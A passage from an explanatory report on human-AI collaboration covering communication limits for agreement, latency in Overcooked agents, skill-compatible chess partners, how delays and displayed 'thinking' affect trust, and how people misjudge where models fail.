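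The proof requires each round of messages to teach at least one party something new for as long as they disagree. In the bridge example, this stops being true once both parties know both reports. Neither has anything left to reveal, so someone has to inspect the bridge. The result therefore applies better to disagreements that further evidence can settle than to differences in prior belief that no available evidence would change.

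The formula with $D$ is also an upper bound. It says how many messages are enough and doesn't rule out a faster method. To show how much communication some problems require, Nayebi constructs a task in which each agent privately holds a number and all of them have to agree on the scaled sum. For $M$ tasks and $N$ agents, the lower bound is of the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. This holds even if the agents share a prior and have unlimited compute, because they can't calculate a number that nobody has told them.

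For one person and one machine, the bound requires little communication. Agreeing to within 1% on one task takes about six bits, roughly one typed character, and agreeing on a million tasks would take less than a megabyte. The requirement becomes prohibitive only when the number of separate tasks is astronomically large. The construction also makes the tasks unrelated, so agreeing on one doesn't help with the next. But people's preferences usually carry over from one task to another, which is why an assistant can learn from a few corrections.

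The $N^2$ growth looks less secure. Nayebi adds up the communication that every pair of agents needs, but in this example the agents could pass a running total down a line and then send the answer back. Communication would then grow roughly with the number of agents instead of the number of pairs.

Nayebi then considers agents with limited compute. These agents can't calculate their expectations exactly, so they estimate them using two basic operations. They can evaluate how well a state meets the objective and sample from another agent's prior. The time each operation takes differs between humans and AI systems, because asking a person usually takes much longer. The messages may also contain errors. The agents can still agree with high probability, but the time Nayebi's method needs can grow exponentially with the number of states, tasks and agents. This exponential time is another upper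 bound, so it doesn't by itself show that every method would be as slow.

Measuring human and machine query times separately shows where the time would go. Suppose that a query takes a person ten seconds and a machine a hundredth of a second, and that the method needs a million queries to each. The machine would finish in under three hours, while the person would need 116 days without a break. Halving the number of questions to the person would save 58 days, while doubling the machine's speed would save less than an hour and a half.

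## Joint work at different speeds and levels of skill

A person and a machine can exchange messages at very different speeds without harm if nothing changes while one waits for the other. But when they share a kitchen or a road, the situation keeps changing, and a partner that thinks for too long acts on outdated information. A skilled partner can also cause problems by setting up a position that only an equally skilled player could use. For both reasons, how well a machine performs alone is a poor guide to how useful it is to a partner.

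### Why a late plan can be worse than a crude one

Researchers often study differences in speed with *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks fetch and prepare ingredients, assemble dishes and serve them. Each order has a time limit, and they lose points for every order they miss. Both cooks act at the same time, and food spoils if nobody takes it off the heat.

In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a hard version of the game, with burgers, that advances every quarter of a second. They first had each of 28 language models run the kitchen alone for 20 games. Each model read a description of the kitchen and chose its next task, such as cooking beef or serving a burger. For comparison, they wrote a simple controller by hand, a finite automaton whose rules pick the next task with no measurable delay.

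The controller beat all 28 models. The table shows a selection.

| Player | Delay before each task (seconds) | Points gained per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 0.0 | 5.6 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 2.0 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-14b | 1.6 | 2.3 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8 | 1.4 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 6.5 | 1.4 | −5 |
| o3-mini | 5.1 | 0.9 | −20.5 |
| Ministral-3b | 0.6 | 0.0 | −40 |
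| DeepSeek-R1-70b | 6.7 | 0.4 | −42.5 |

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V2.5 gained about the same number of points per task, but DeepSeek-V2.5 took eight times as long to choose each task and finished about 30 points behind. The game advanced 26 steps in the 6.5 seconds DeepSeek-V2.5 took for each choice. Speed alone was not enough, since Ministral-3b answered quickly but never made a valid move and scored −40, the penalty for missing four orders. DeepSeek-R1-70b, a reasoning model, did make moves but scored slightly below −40.

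The reasoning models also gained few points per task. Their choices may have been poor to begin with, or they may have been good choices for a kitchen that no longer existed. Suppose a plan is worth $q$ when the agent starts thinking, and something happens at random, on average once every $\tau$ seconds, that makes the plan useless. If the agent takes $t$ seconds to think, the plan's expected value is

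$$q\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

As an invented example, suppose a careful plan is worth 10 and takes 6.5 seconds, while a crude one is worth 5 and takes 0.9 seconds. If the kitchen changes every 4 seconds, the careful plan is worth 2.0 on average by the time it is ready, and the crude one 4.0. If the kitchen changes every 40 seconds, the values are 8.5 and 4.9, so the careful plan is better. The formula also overstates the value of slow planning, because it counts an outdated plan as worth zero, when an agent that follows one can lose points by serving a burger nobody wants any more.

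Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they had models write out their reasoning before deciding. Most models then gained more points per task, but many ended with lower scores because of the added delay. GPT-4o's gain per task rose from 2.0 to 3.1, while its delay rose from 0.9 to 7.1 seconds and its score fell from 46 to 21. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of written reasoning, since the models could now also assign themselves several tasks at once.

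### A fast component and a slow one

An agent can be both fast and careful if one part of it keeps acting while another thinks. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent of this kind, built for a version of Overcooked in which players make soups and can chat. The agent has three parts that run at different speeds. A large language model, GPT-3.5, infers what the person wants and replies to messages. A smaller one, Llama 2, picks the next task, and a script turns each task into individual moves.

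If a person asks for some chopped tomatoes and later says "one more", the large model has to use the earlier conversation to work out that she means another tomato. Meanwhile, the small model acts on her literal words, then switches to the large model's interpretation when it arrives. The agent took 1.1 seconds on average to choose a task after a command, compared with 4.2 seconds when the large model chose the tasks itself.

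Sixty volunteers, fifteen in each of four kitchens, played with the full agent and with two reduced versions that kept the script but only one of the language models.

| Kitchen | Large model and script | Small model and script | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
| Quick (more orders, faster play) | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |
| Partition (cooks fully separated) | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |

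The full agent scored three times as high as the slow version in the partitioned kitchen, where neither cook can finish an order alone. In the other kitchens, a person can work around a slow partner. Only 27% of the slow version's attempts to serve a dish were useful, against 100% for the full agent. Besides its delay, the slow version lacked a filter that the other two versions used to avoid poor choices. The filter relied on task values that the researchers had set by hand, and GPT-3.5 could not use it. In a separate test, the small model kept making a soup that the player had requested once, long after the order had gone.

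Zhang and colleagues replaced the small model with their hand-written controller, since most of the small models they had tested were quick but ineffective. Their agent works as follows:

1. The controller always has a next task, so the agent never stands still while a language model thinks.
2. Every so often, a language model writes a few lines of code that change the controller's priorities. One such rule tells it to cook more beef whenever fewer than three portions are ready or on the heat.
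3. Separately, the model reviews the game so far and describes the partner's habits, such as whether she prefers cooking to serving.
4. It then uses this description and the score to revise a short set of guidelines, which it consults the next time it writes code.

The researchers tested this design with scripted partners that could each do only one job. The results for OpenAI's o3-mini show that the value of reasoning depends on what else the agent can do in the meantime.

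| o3-mini's reasoning effort | Reasoning without the controller | Controller, guidelines | Controller, guidelines and description of partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0 | 44.8 | 51.3 |
| Medium | −10.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| High | −43.0 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Without the controller, the score fell with every increase in effort, and at high effort the agent contributed nothing to the dishes the team served. With the controller and guidelines, the score rose with effort, although the difference between low and high effort was less than two standard errors. When the description of the partner was added, the score showed no clear trend with effort. Across all 17 models and settings, the full design averaged 46.6 points, compared with 11.8 and 15.5 for the two designs without the controller. However, GPT-4o gained almost nothing over the better of the two older designs, and Qwen2.5-72b did worse.

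The trial with people had 71 students, of whom 68 gave usable data. Each played two games of about two minutes with each of four agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent | First kitchen (36 people) | Second kitchen (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before each decision, plus controller | 99.0 | 115.0 |
| Reflection after failures, plus controller | 97.8 | 119.7 |
| New design without description of partner | 103.2 | 152.0 |
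| Full new design | 111.5 | 160.6 |

The new design's advantage is large in the second kitchen but little more than one standard error in the first. The description of the partner added only eight or nine points in each kitchen, which is less than the uncertainty in the difference if the scores are treated as independent, though Zhang and colleagues credit it with a significant improvement. Everyone played with all four agents, so a paired comparison might be more sensitive. In the second kitchen people preferred the version without the description, perhaps because that version did slightly more of the work.

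All four agents in this trial had the fast controller, so the trial compares only ways of thinking slowly. The evidence that a fast component helps human partners comes from the earlier trial by Liu and colleagues. Nobody in the later trial played with the controller alone, so it doesn't show how much the language model added. The models in both studies are now old, and a current model may choose better and faster than GPT-4o did, so the delays could be quite different today. An agent that chooses better by thinking longer still needs something to do while it thinks.

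### Agents that wait for people

In office work, it is often the agent that waits for the human. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a 2026 report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on how its own staff work with AI agents. By August, the agents were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. The agents also spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

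Inc. Russia also gives the 80% figure, but neither account explains how Anthropic measured it, and its meaning depends on the method. An engineer who leaves a session open over lunch adds an hour of waiting without delaying any work she cares about. The six-to-one ratio is just as hard to interpret. If it counts whole sessions, and 80% of each one is waiting, the agents did about 1.2 hours of work for every human hour.

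An agent can spend most of its time waiting even when a person replies within minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study, which found that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds at a time. If a person takes three minutes to notice that the agent has stopped, read its output and reply, the agent is idle 80% of the time. The longest 0.1% of work stretches, however, lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes three months earlier.

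People who supervise several agents face a harder limit. Suppose each agent works for $w$ minutes and then needs $h$ minutes of a person's attention before it can continue. With $n$ agents, the number of steps they complete per minute is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{n}{w+h},\ \frac{1}{h}\right).$$

The first term is the most the agents could do if they got prompt replies, and the second is the most one person can handle. The times in the table are invented.

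| Arrangement | Steps per minute | Share of time each agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one minute of work, one of attention | 1 | 50% |
| Five agents, same times | 1 | 80% |
| Five agents that work twice as fast | 1 | 90% |
| Five agents that need half the attention | 2 | 60% |

Once two agents take up all of a person's time, adding more agents or making them faster only makes them wait longer for the person. Output rises when each step needs less of the person's time, as in the earlier example of a person and a machine exchanging queries.

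The press accounts suggest that Anthropic's staff are close to this limit. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) adds that the report describes human attention as the new bottleneck, and that time in meetings rose by 20% in a year. The accounts disagree about how long non-technical employees would need to read everything their agents produce. Infobae gives more than half a working day per week, while Inc. Russia gives half of all working time, about five times as much. Anthropic sells these agents and its staff use them unusually heavily, so other workplaces may differ.

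An employee can always save attention by approving the agent's work without reading it. Inc. Russia cites a professor at Drexel University who warns that after months of reliable output, people learn that checking rarely changes anything, and then miss an error when one occurs. The attention saved in the last row of the table is safe to save only if the agent's work becomes easier to check.

### When a strong partner is hard to follow

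Differences in skill can cause trouble even when both partners have plenty of time. Professional chess commentators call a move that only a computer would play an "engine move". Amateurs who copy such a move often can't follow it up, because it is good only if the player can find the next one.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, measured this with teams of two chess programs, one strong and one weak. The strong program was Leela, an open-source relative of AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which plays far above human level. The weak one was the version of Maia trained on the games of players rated 1100, who rank in roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess. Two such teams played each other in one of two formats:

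- **Tag team.** Before every move, a coin toss decides which of the two partners makes it. They can't consult each other.
- **Hand and brain.** The strong partner, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak partner, the hand, then chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The first format resembles a self-driving car that may hand control to its driver at any moment. The second is more like a program that narrows down the options and leaves the final choice to a person.

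The researchers built three alternatives to Leela. The *tree* agent is Maia with search added, so it looks ahead assuming that everyone plays like Maia. The *expector* agent directly calculates what a weak partner would do. In the tag-team format, it simulates the next two moves for each of the four possible results of the coin tosses, then picks the move with the best average chance of winning. As a brain, it averages over the moves that Maia is likely to make with each type of piece. The *attuned* agent is a copy of Leela trained further on 10,000 games played by teams of Leela and Maia.

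Each alternative then played with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives the percentage of points won, counting a draw as half a win, so two equal teams would each score 50%.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela, without partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag team), 4.5% (hand and brain) |
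| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents made better partners than Leela, although Leela beats each of them easily in ordinary chess. Playing weakly and resembling the partner don't explain this, because a second Maia did badly in both formats.

Leela's mistake as a partner is to choose moves as though it will also play the ones that follow. Suppose it can launch an attack that wins 80% of the time if Leela makes the team's next move, but only 40% if Maia does. A quieter move wins 70% of the time with Leela to follow and 60% with Maia. Leela prefers the attack. With a coin toss to decide who moves next, the attack wins 60% of the time on average and the quiet move 65%. (These numbers are also invented.)

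In the real games too, the expector agent played slightly worse than Leela, but its partner played better than Leela's. The expector agent's own moves gave away an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. The Maia on its team gave away 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 given away by the Maia on Leela's team.

Part of that gap comes from making the other team's Maia play worse. In tests by Hamade and colleagues, a version of the expector agent that only set traps for the weak opponent scored 62.5%, and one that only tried to make its own partner's next move easier scored 57.0%. In hand and brain, the tree agent had the best score largely because the opposing team made errors, even though its choices of piece led its own hand to play slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen freely. Most joint work has no weak opponent to trap, so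 the 57.0% is a better indication of what an agent gains from helping its partner.

Allowing for a partner also takes compute. The expector agent has to run several engines for every move it considers, and checking every legal move could take up to hundreds of times as much computation. In the tag-team format, it therefore considered only five candidate moves and evaluated each with a much shallower search than Leela's. These limits may explain some of its weakness in ordinary chess.

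### Performance alone and value to a partner

These results require two separate measures of an agent. Let $S(a)$ be the average score of agent $a$ when it works alone, and $T(a, h)$ the average score when it works with partner $h$. The agent's value to that partner is

$$W(a; h) = T(a, h) - S(h),$$

which is how much better the partner does with the agent than without it. One agent can have a higher $S$ than another and a lower $W$ for a given partner, as Leela does.

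The chess results are enough to calculate $W$ for hand and brain. Maia scored 40% when it played without a brain against the team of Leela and Maia. That team would score 50% against an identical one.

| Brain | Team's score $T$ | Value to Maia $W$ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 60.0% | +20.0 |
| Expector | 56.5% | +16.5 |
| Attuned | 55.0% | +15.0 |
| Leela | 50.0% | +10.0 |
| A second Maia | 27.5% | −12.5 |

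Leela is still a useful partner for Maia, but it helps only half as much as the tree agent, even though the tree agent almost never beats Leela when each plays without a partner. A second Maia makes the play worse, because it often restricts the hand to the wrong type of piece and is too weak to make up for this by correcting the hand's mistakes.

Calculating $W$ requires a trial in which the partner works alone. The Minecraft study had one, and $W$ was nine percentage points for AssistanceZero with the simulated builder. Neither Overcooked trial had people cook alone, so those trials can't show how much better people did with any of the agents than without one. They can still rank the agents as partners, because $S(h)$ cancels out when comparing two agents with the same partner.

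An agent that helps one partner can also hurt another. Hamade and colleagues paired agents designed for the weak Maia with a stronger version, trained on players rated 1900. In three of the six combinations of agent and format, the agent's team lost to Leela's team. The tree agent's tag-team score fell to 41.5%. But every agent designed for the stronger Maia still beat Leela when paired with the weaker one. The researchers suggest that agents designed for weak players take risks to exploit mistakes that better players don't make. A designer who is unsure of a partner's skill might therefore do better to overestimate it slightly.

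An agent designed for one partner may not suit another of the same strength. The researchers weakened the engine Stockfish until it played about as well as the weak Maia, and used it as the junior player. With this partner, the expector agent designed for Maia scored 44.0%, while one designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55.0%. Stockfish and Maia make different mistakes even when they play at the same level, as the earlier comparison of depth-limited engines with human players would suggest.

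The agents coped better with smaller differences in style. Hamade and colleagues took 23 versions of Maia, each imitating a particular Lichess player, and paired each one with an expector agent that knew only how players of about that rating tend to move. The median score was 53.3%, and the agent did significantly better than Leela with 18 of the 23. With two other imitated players, an agent with a model of the individual scored 68% and 66.5%, while one with only a general model scored 57% and 53%.

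### From engine partners to people

Every partner in the chess study was a program, and the researchers suggest trials with human players as a next step. Maia imitates people's typical mistakes well, but it matches only about half of their moves. The expector agent also used the weak partner itself as its model of that partner, which no agent can do with a person. The drop from 66.5% to 53.3% with imitated individuals gives some idea of how much an imperfect model reduces performance, but a real person could differ from the model more than an imitation does.

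Maia also never adapts. A person who plays many games with Leela might learn to follow its plans, which would make Leela more useful to her. She might instead defer to it or stop trying to understand it. An agent that always steers towards easy positions could help her win now but give her less to learn from. The study can't show which of these would happen.

There is some anecdotal evidence that strong human players make similar allowances. Hamade and colleagues cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who said that as the brain he often picks moves that are not the best available but suit a weaker hand. People can also talk to each other, which both formats rule out. If Leela could tell its partner what the attack was for, the partner might find the next move, and the strongest move might then be the best one for the team.

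## What people infer about a machine's limits

Hamade and colleagues built chess programs that could plan with a copy of their weak partner. A person working with a machine has no such copy and rarely knows the machine's compute budget. She has to judge its limits from what appears on her screen and how it did on earlier tasks. Both can mislead her, because they also depend on things unrelated to the machine's ability or effort.

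### Slow answers

Suppose the delivery program takes thirty seconds to return a route instead of the usual two. The driver might think that it is struggling, or that it has searched more carefully. In the earlier example, thirty seconds of planning produced a 58-minute route instead of a 64-minute one. But if the program planned for two seconds and spent the other 28 waiting for a busy server, the route is no better than usual.

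People seem to take slowness as a bad sign when a machine makes predictions. Efendić and colleagues (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people judged slow algorithmic predictions less accurate and relied on them less. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, explain that people saw slowness as a sign of effort but thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm, so they did not value the extra effort.

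In other settings people value the extra time. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated a poem or painting more highly when told it had taken longer to make. Observers also prefer a decision-maker to give a decision as much thought as its difficulty warrants.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, found a similar preference with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Each of 240 people used it for three tasks, which involved either creating something, such as a slogan, or giving advice, such as replying to a friend considering a new career. Each person had the same wait before the first word throughout, either 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the text then appeared at a fixed speed.

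People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness at 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, while the rating after 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. The wait had no significant effect on trust or on how many prompts people sent. It explained only about 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness ratings, and the usefulness result is weak evidence because usefulness was one of seven ratings tested.

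The longer waits involved no extra thinking, because the server requested each answer immediately and held back the text until the set time. Even so, 43 of the 140 people who noticed a delay described it as the AI thinking or processing. About 14% attributed it to a technical problem, mostly after the longest waits.

### Visible thinking

Many chatbots now display some "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people each told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before the advice appeared, two groups saw a thinking panel for five seconds, which emphasised emotional support for one group and expertise for the other. A third group saw no panel.

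| Average rating | No thinking | Emotional support | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Perceived empathy (0 to 100) | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

The expertise panel significantly raised understanding and trust compared with no panel, and the emotional panel significantly raised empathy and warmth. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly.

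The panels contained no information about how the chatbot had arrived at its advice. GPT-4o wrote them in response to a separate request for a statement of values and intentions, and the instructions for the advice were the same in all three groups. Still, one participant said that the chatbot "took some time to think through my problem". The panel led some people to expect more personal advice than they received, and some found the wait irritating. Since the group without a panel also had no five-second wait, the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the delay.

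### Answers that appear all at once

The largest effect in these studies comes from answers that appeared almost instantly. Chen and colleagues used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site normally streams each answer, showing the text as the model writes it. From March 2026, it stored answers to save money. When a visitor repeated an earlier question, the software chose at random between generating a new answer and replaying a stored one from the same model. The designers meant the replay to look like streaming, but a fault cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 for a new answer.

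In 1,005 votes that picked a winner, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4). The wording did not cause this, since the 265 stored texts that received such votes in both forms won 57% of the time when streamed and 29% when replayed. Voters were also 23 points less likely to call the replayed text complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

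The site's designers had expected faster answers to do better. One explanation for the opposite result is that people give credit for work they can see. Chen and colleagues cite a 2011 study of simulated travel and dating websites, in which users valued a service more if it displayed the search in progress. The number of sites it actually searched made no difference. Another explanation is that people find text easier to follow when it appears gradually. Both explanations fit the voting data, so the researchers propose telling half the readers that software sets the pace regardless of the model's work. If readers penalize fast answers because they assume less work went into them, telling them this should reduce the penalty.

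Chen and colleagues found no evidence that extra time improved an answer's chance of winning once it had started streaming. In 324,029 conversations, they compared answers that took different times because the companies running the models were more or less busy. They estimated that doubling the time had an effect between a loss of 5.4 points in the chance of winning and a gain of 1.4. Doubling the wait also reduced the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 points, from an average of 23%. The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, although the drop was much smaller for GPT-4-class models than for the older GPT-3.5.

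### When a delay counts for or against a machine

How people interpret a machine's delay probably depends a lot on how hard they think the task is for it. A slow prediction looks like a problem if they think prediction should be easy for a computer, whereas a pause before career advice may seem appropriate. Tan and colleagues found no difference between creating and advising in how the wait affected ratings, but people may think the two are about equally hard for a machine.

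Perceived difficulty can't explain everything, because many of the repeated questions on compar:IA were as simple as asking for the capital of France, and users still preferred other answers to instant ones. Seeing the text appear mattered more to them than the total time. The length of the wait also mattered in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, where waits beyond 9 seconds didn't make answers seem more thoughtful, and people most often suspected a fault at 20 seconds. These comparisons are tentative because none of the studies varied difficulty, delay and display together.

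The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. A designer who looked only at ratings of thoughtfulness might add a delay, while one who looked at follow-up questions would remove it.

Response time is a poor measure of computation. Even after Chen and colleagues controlled for the model, the month and the amount of answer and reasoning text, an answer one standard deviation slower than usual took about 1.9 times as long. So a person who sees one answer take twice as long as another can't conclude that the model did twice the work.

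### Generalising from successes and failures

The tasks a machine gets right are better evidence of its ability than the time it takes, but a person can check only a small part of what it might do, so she has to generalise from the answers she has seen to the ones she hasn't. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule people use for this the *human generalisation function*.

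They first show why it matters for choosing a model. Let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h(x \mid f)$ be the share of a user's questions that are $x$. The model's success rate in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x)).$$

People choose which questions to give a model based on what they think it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user realises this and gives it nothing else. A better model can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. Its user sees it do well and gives it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers. The better model is then right 67% of the time and the weaker one 100%, even though the better model can solve everything the weaker one can.

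To find out how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs more likely to prompt a revision, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise their estimates. For random pairs, BERT predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

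Some of the ways people revised their beliefs about a model were reasonable but wrong. Llama-2-70B correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could solve an almost identically worded problem, which it got wrong. Generalising this way would work well enough when judging a person, who would probably solve both problems the same way.

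Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' results. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the person's belief that the model will be right, each question contributes

$$y\,b + \alpha(1 - y)(1 - b)$$

to the score. The weight $\alpha$ is larger when mistakes are more costly. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so a weight of 99 means a required confidence of 99%. The researchers then scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

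| Model | Required confidence 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when the stakes are high, more capable models can do worse on the work people choose for them, because a few good answers make people overconfident in them.

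At the 99% level, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, and the scaling removes nearly all the credit for getting fewer wrong. The last column therefore shows only how much people would doubt each model on the questions it got wrong. They would doubt GPT-4 slightly less than Alpaca, with average confidence just over 60% for both. But someone who gave both models the same questions would get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4.

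The gap of 0.013 between those two models is also small for a calculation based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs used in the calculation are BERT's predictions, and nobody in the study chose which work to give a model. All the models are now old. Current models fail on different questions, and people have had more practice with them, so the effect may have changed in size or even direction.

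### Updates that move the errors

When a developer improves a machine, a person's knowledge of where it fails can become out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but it now makes errors for elderly patients, whose predictions she still trusts.

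A system's *error boundary* is the rule that separates its failures from its successes. An update is *compatible* if the new version gets right everything the old one got right. Developers can measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in an online game. Workers judged whether boxes were defective with the help of an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. They could accept its answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or use a perfect but slow method that earned nothing. Always accepting would also earn nothing on average. To make money, they had to learn Marvin's error boundary, for example that it failed on all blue squares.

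After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which added no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which did add new errors. Workers with the compatible update did better than they would have with no update, while those with the incompatible one did worse, even though Marvin was more accurate.

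The game's payoffs show how large the loss can be. Suppose a worker has learned the old boundary perfectly and sees 100 more boxes. In this example's incompatible case, all of Marvin's new errors fall on boxes where she had learned to trust its answers.

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, old habits | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
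| Incompatible update, old habits | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Either update, new boundary learned | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

The loss lasts only until she learns the new boundary, but it could do serious harm if the decisions are about patients instead of boxes.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. The researchers trained simple prediction systems on 200 examples and then retrained them on 5,000, using data on reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. The new versions were more accurate overall but kept only 40% to 76% of the old versions' correct answers. AISI found the same problem when it compared more recent models with their predecessors.

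Developers can reduce the problem by changing what the training penalises. If $L$ is the usual penalty for errors, the new penalty is

$$L_c = L + \lambda D,$$

where $D$ penalises errors only on examples that the old version got right, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters. In the simulations, a moderate $\lambda$ made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a high degree of compatibility cost more.

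### Dividing effort by a mistaken estimate

People may also know roughly which tasks suit a machine but misjudge how often it succeeds at them. They will then check its work too little or too much. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, August 2026) analyses this problem with a mathematical model.

A worker has a fixed number of hours, $C$, to spend on similar projects. She spends $t_0$ hours setting up each one, the AI attempts it, and she spends $t$ hours checking and correcting the result. The AI succeeds with probability $1 - e^{-\alpha s}$, where $s$ is its scale (the logarithm of the resources behind it) and $\alpha$ is the *scaling factor*, which measures how much this kind of work benefits from scale. If the AI fails, she fixes the project with probability $1 - e^{-t}$. The expected number of successful projects is

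$$R = \left(1 - e^{-\alpha s - t}\right)\frac{C}{t + t_0}.$$

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The best amount of checking satisfies

$$t + t_0 + 1 = e^{\alpha s + t},$$

unless the AI is so good that she should not check at all, which happens when $\alpha s \geq \ln(1 + t_0)$.

The worker knows the AI's scale, perhaps from its name or price, but not the true scaling factor. She chooses $t$ using a perceived factor $\hat\alpha$, while the results depend on the true $\alpha$. For example, she might have 100 hours, need an hour to set up each project, and believe that the scaling factor is twice its true value.

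| AI's true success rate | Rate she believes | Hours checking each project | Projects attempted | Successes | Successes with a correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.15 | 47 | 32 | 32 |
| 16% | 29% | 0.61 | 62 | 34 | 35 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 29 | 38 |
| 50% | 75% | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

When the AI's true success rate rises from 16% to 29%, the number of successful projects falls from 34 to 29, which is fewer than the worker would complete without any AI. She expects half of the AI's attempts to succeed, so she stops checking and starts more projects, but most of them fail. Qi and Wang call this the *scaling paradox*. It disappears in the last row because the AI there is good enough that even a worker with correct beliefs would not check.

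Underestimating the AI does less damage than overestimating it. If a worker used an AI that succeeds 29% of the time but thought it never succeeded, she would check each project for 1.15 hours and still complete 36 successfully, two fewer than the best possible. Qi and Wang prove that when the worker underestimates the scaling factor, a larger AI never reduces the number of successful projects. If the firm pays for every AI attempt, it may profit from mild underestimation, because a worker who checks more starts fewer projects.

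The paper is theoretical and does not test how workers behave. It assumes the worker sets the same checking time for every project before she sees the AI's output. If she could recognise bad output at a glance, she could spend her time on the failures and would lose less from overconfidence. It also assumes her overestimate of the scaling factor does not change as the AI improves, which is doubtful if she learns from her results.

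### Whether experience corrects the errors

In the third row of the example, the worker should notice her mistake fairly quickly if she finds out which projects failed. After 50 projects she would have about 15 successes instead of the 25 she expected. That result is about 60 times as likely at a true success rate of 29% as at 50%, so she would have good reason to start checking again before her hundred hours are up.

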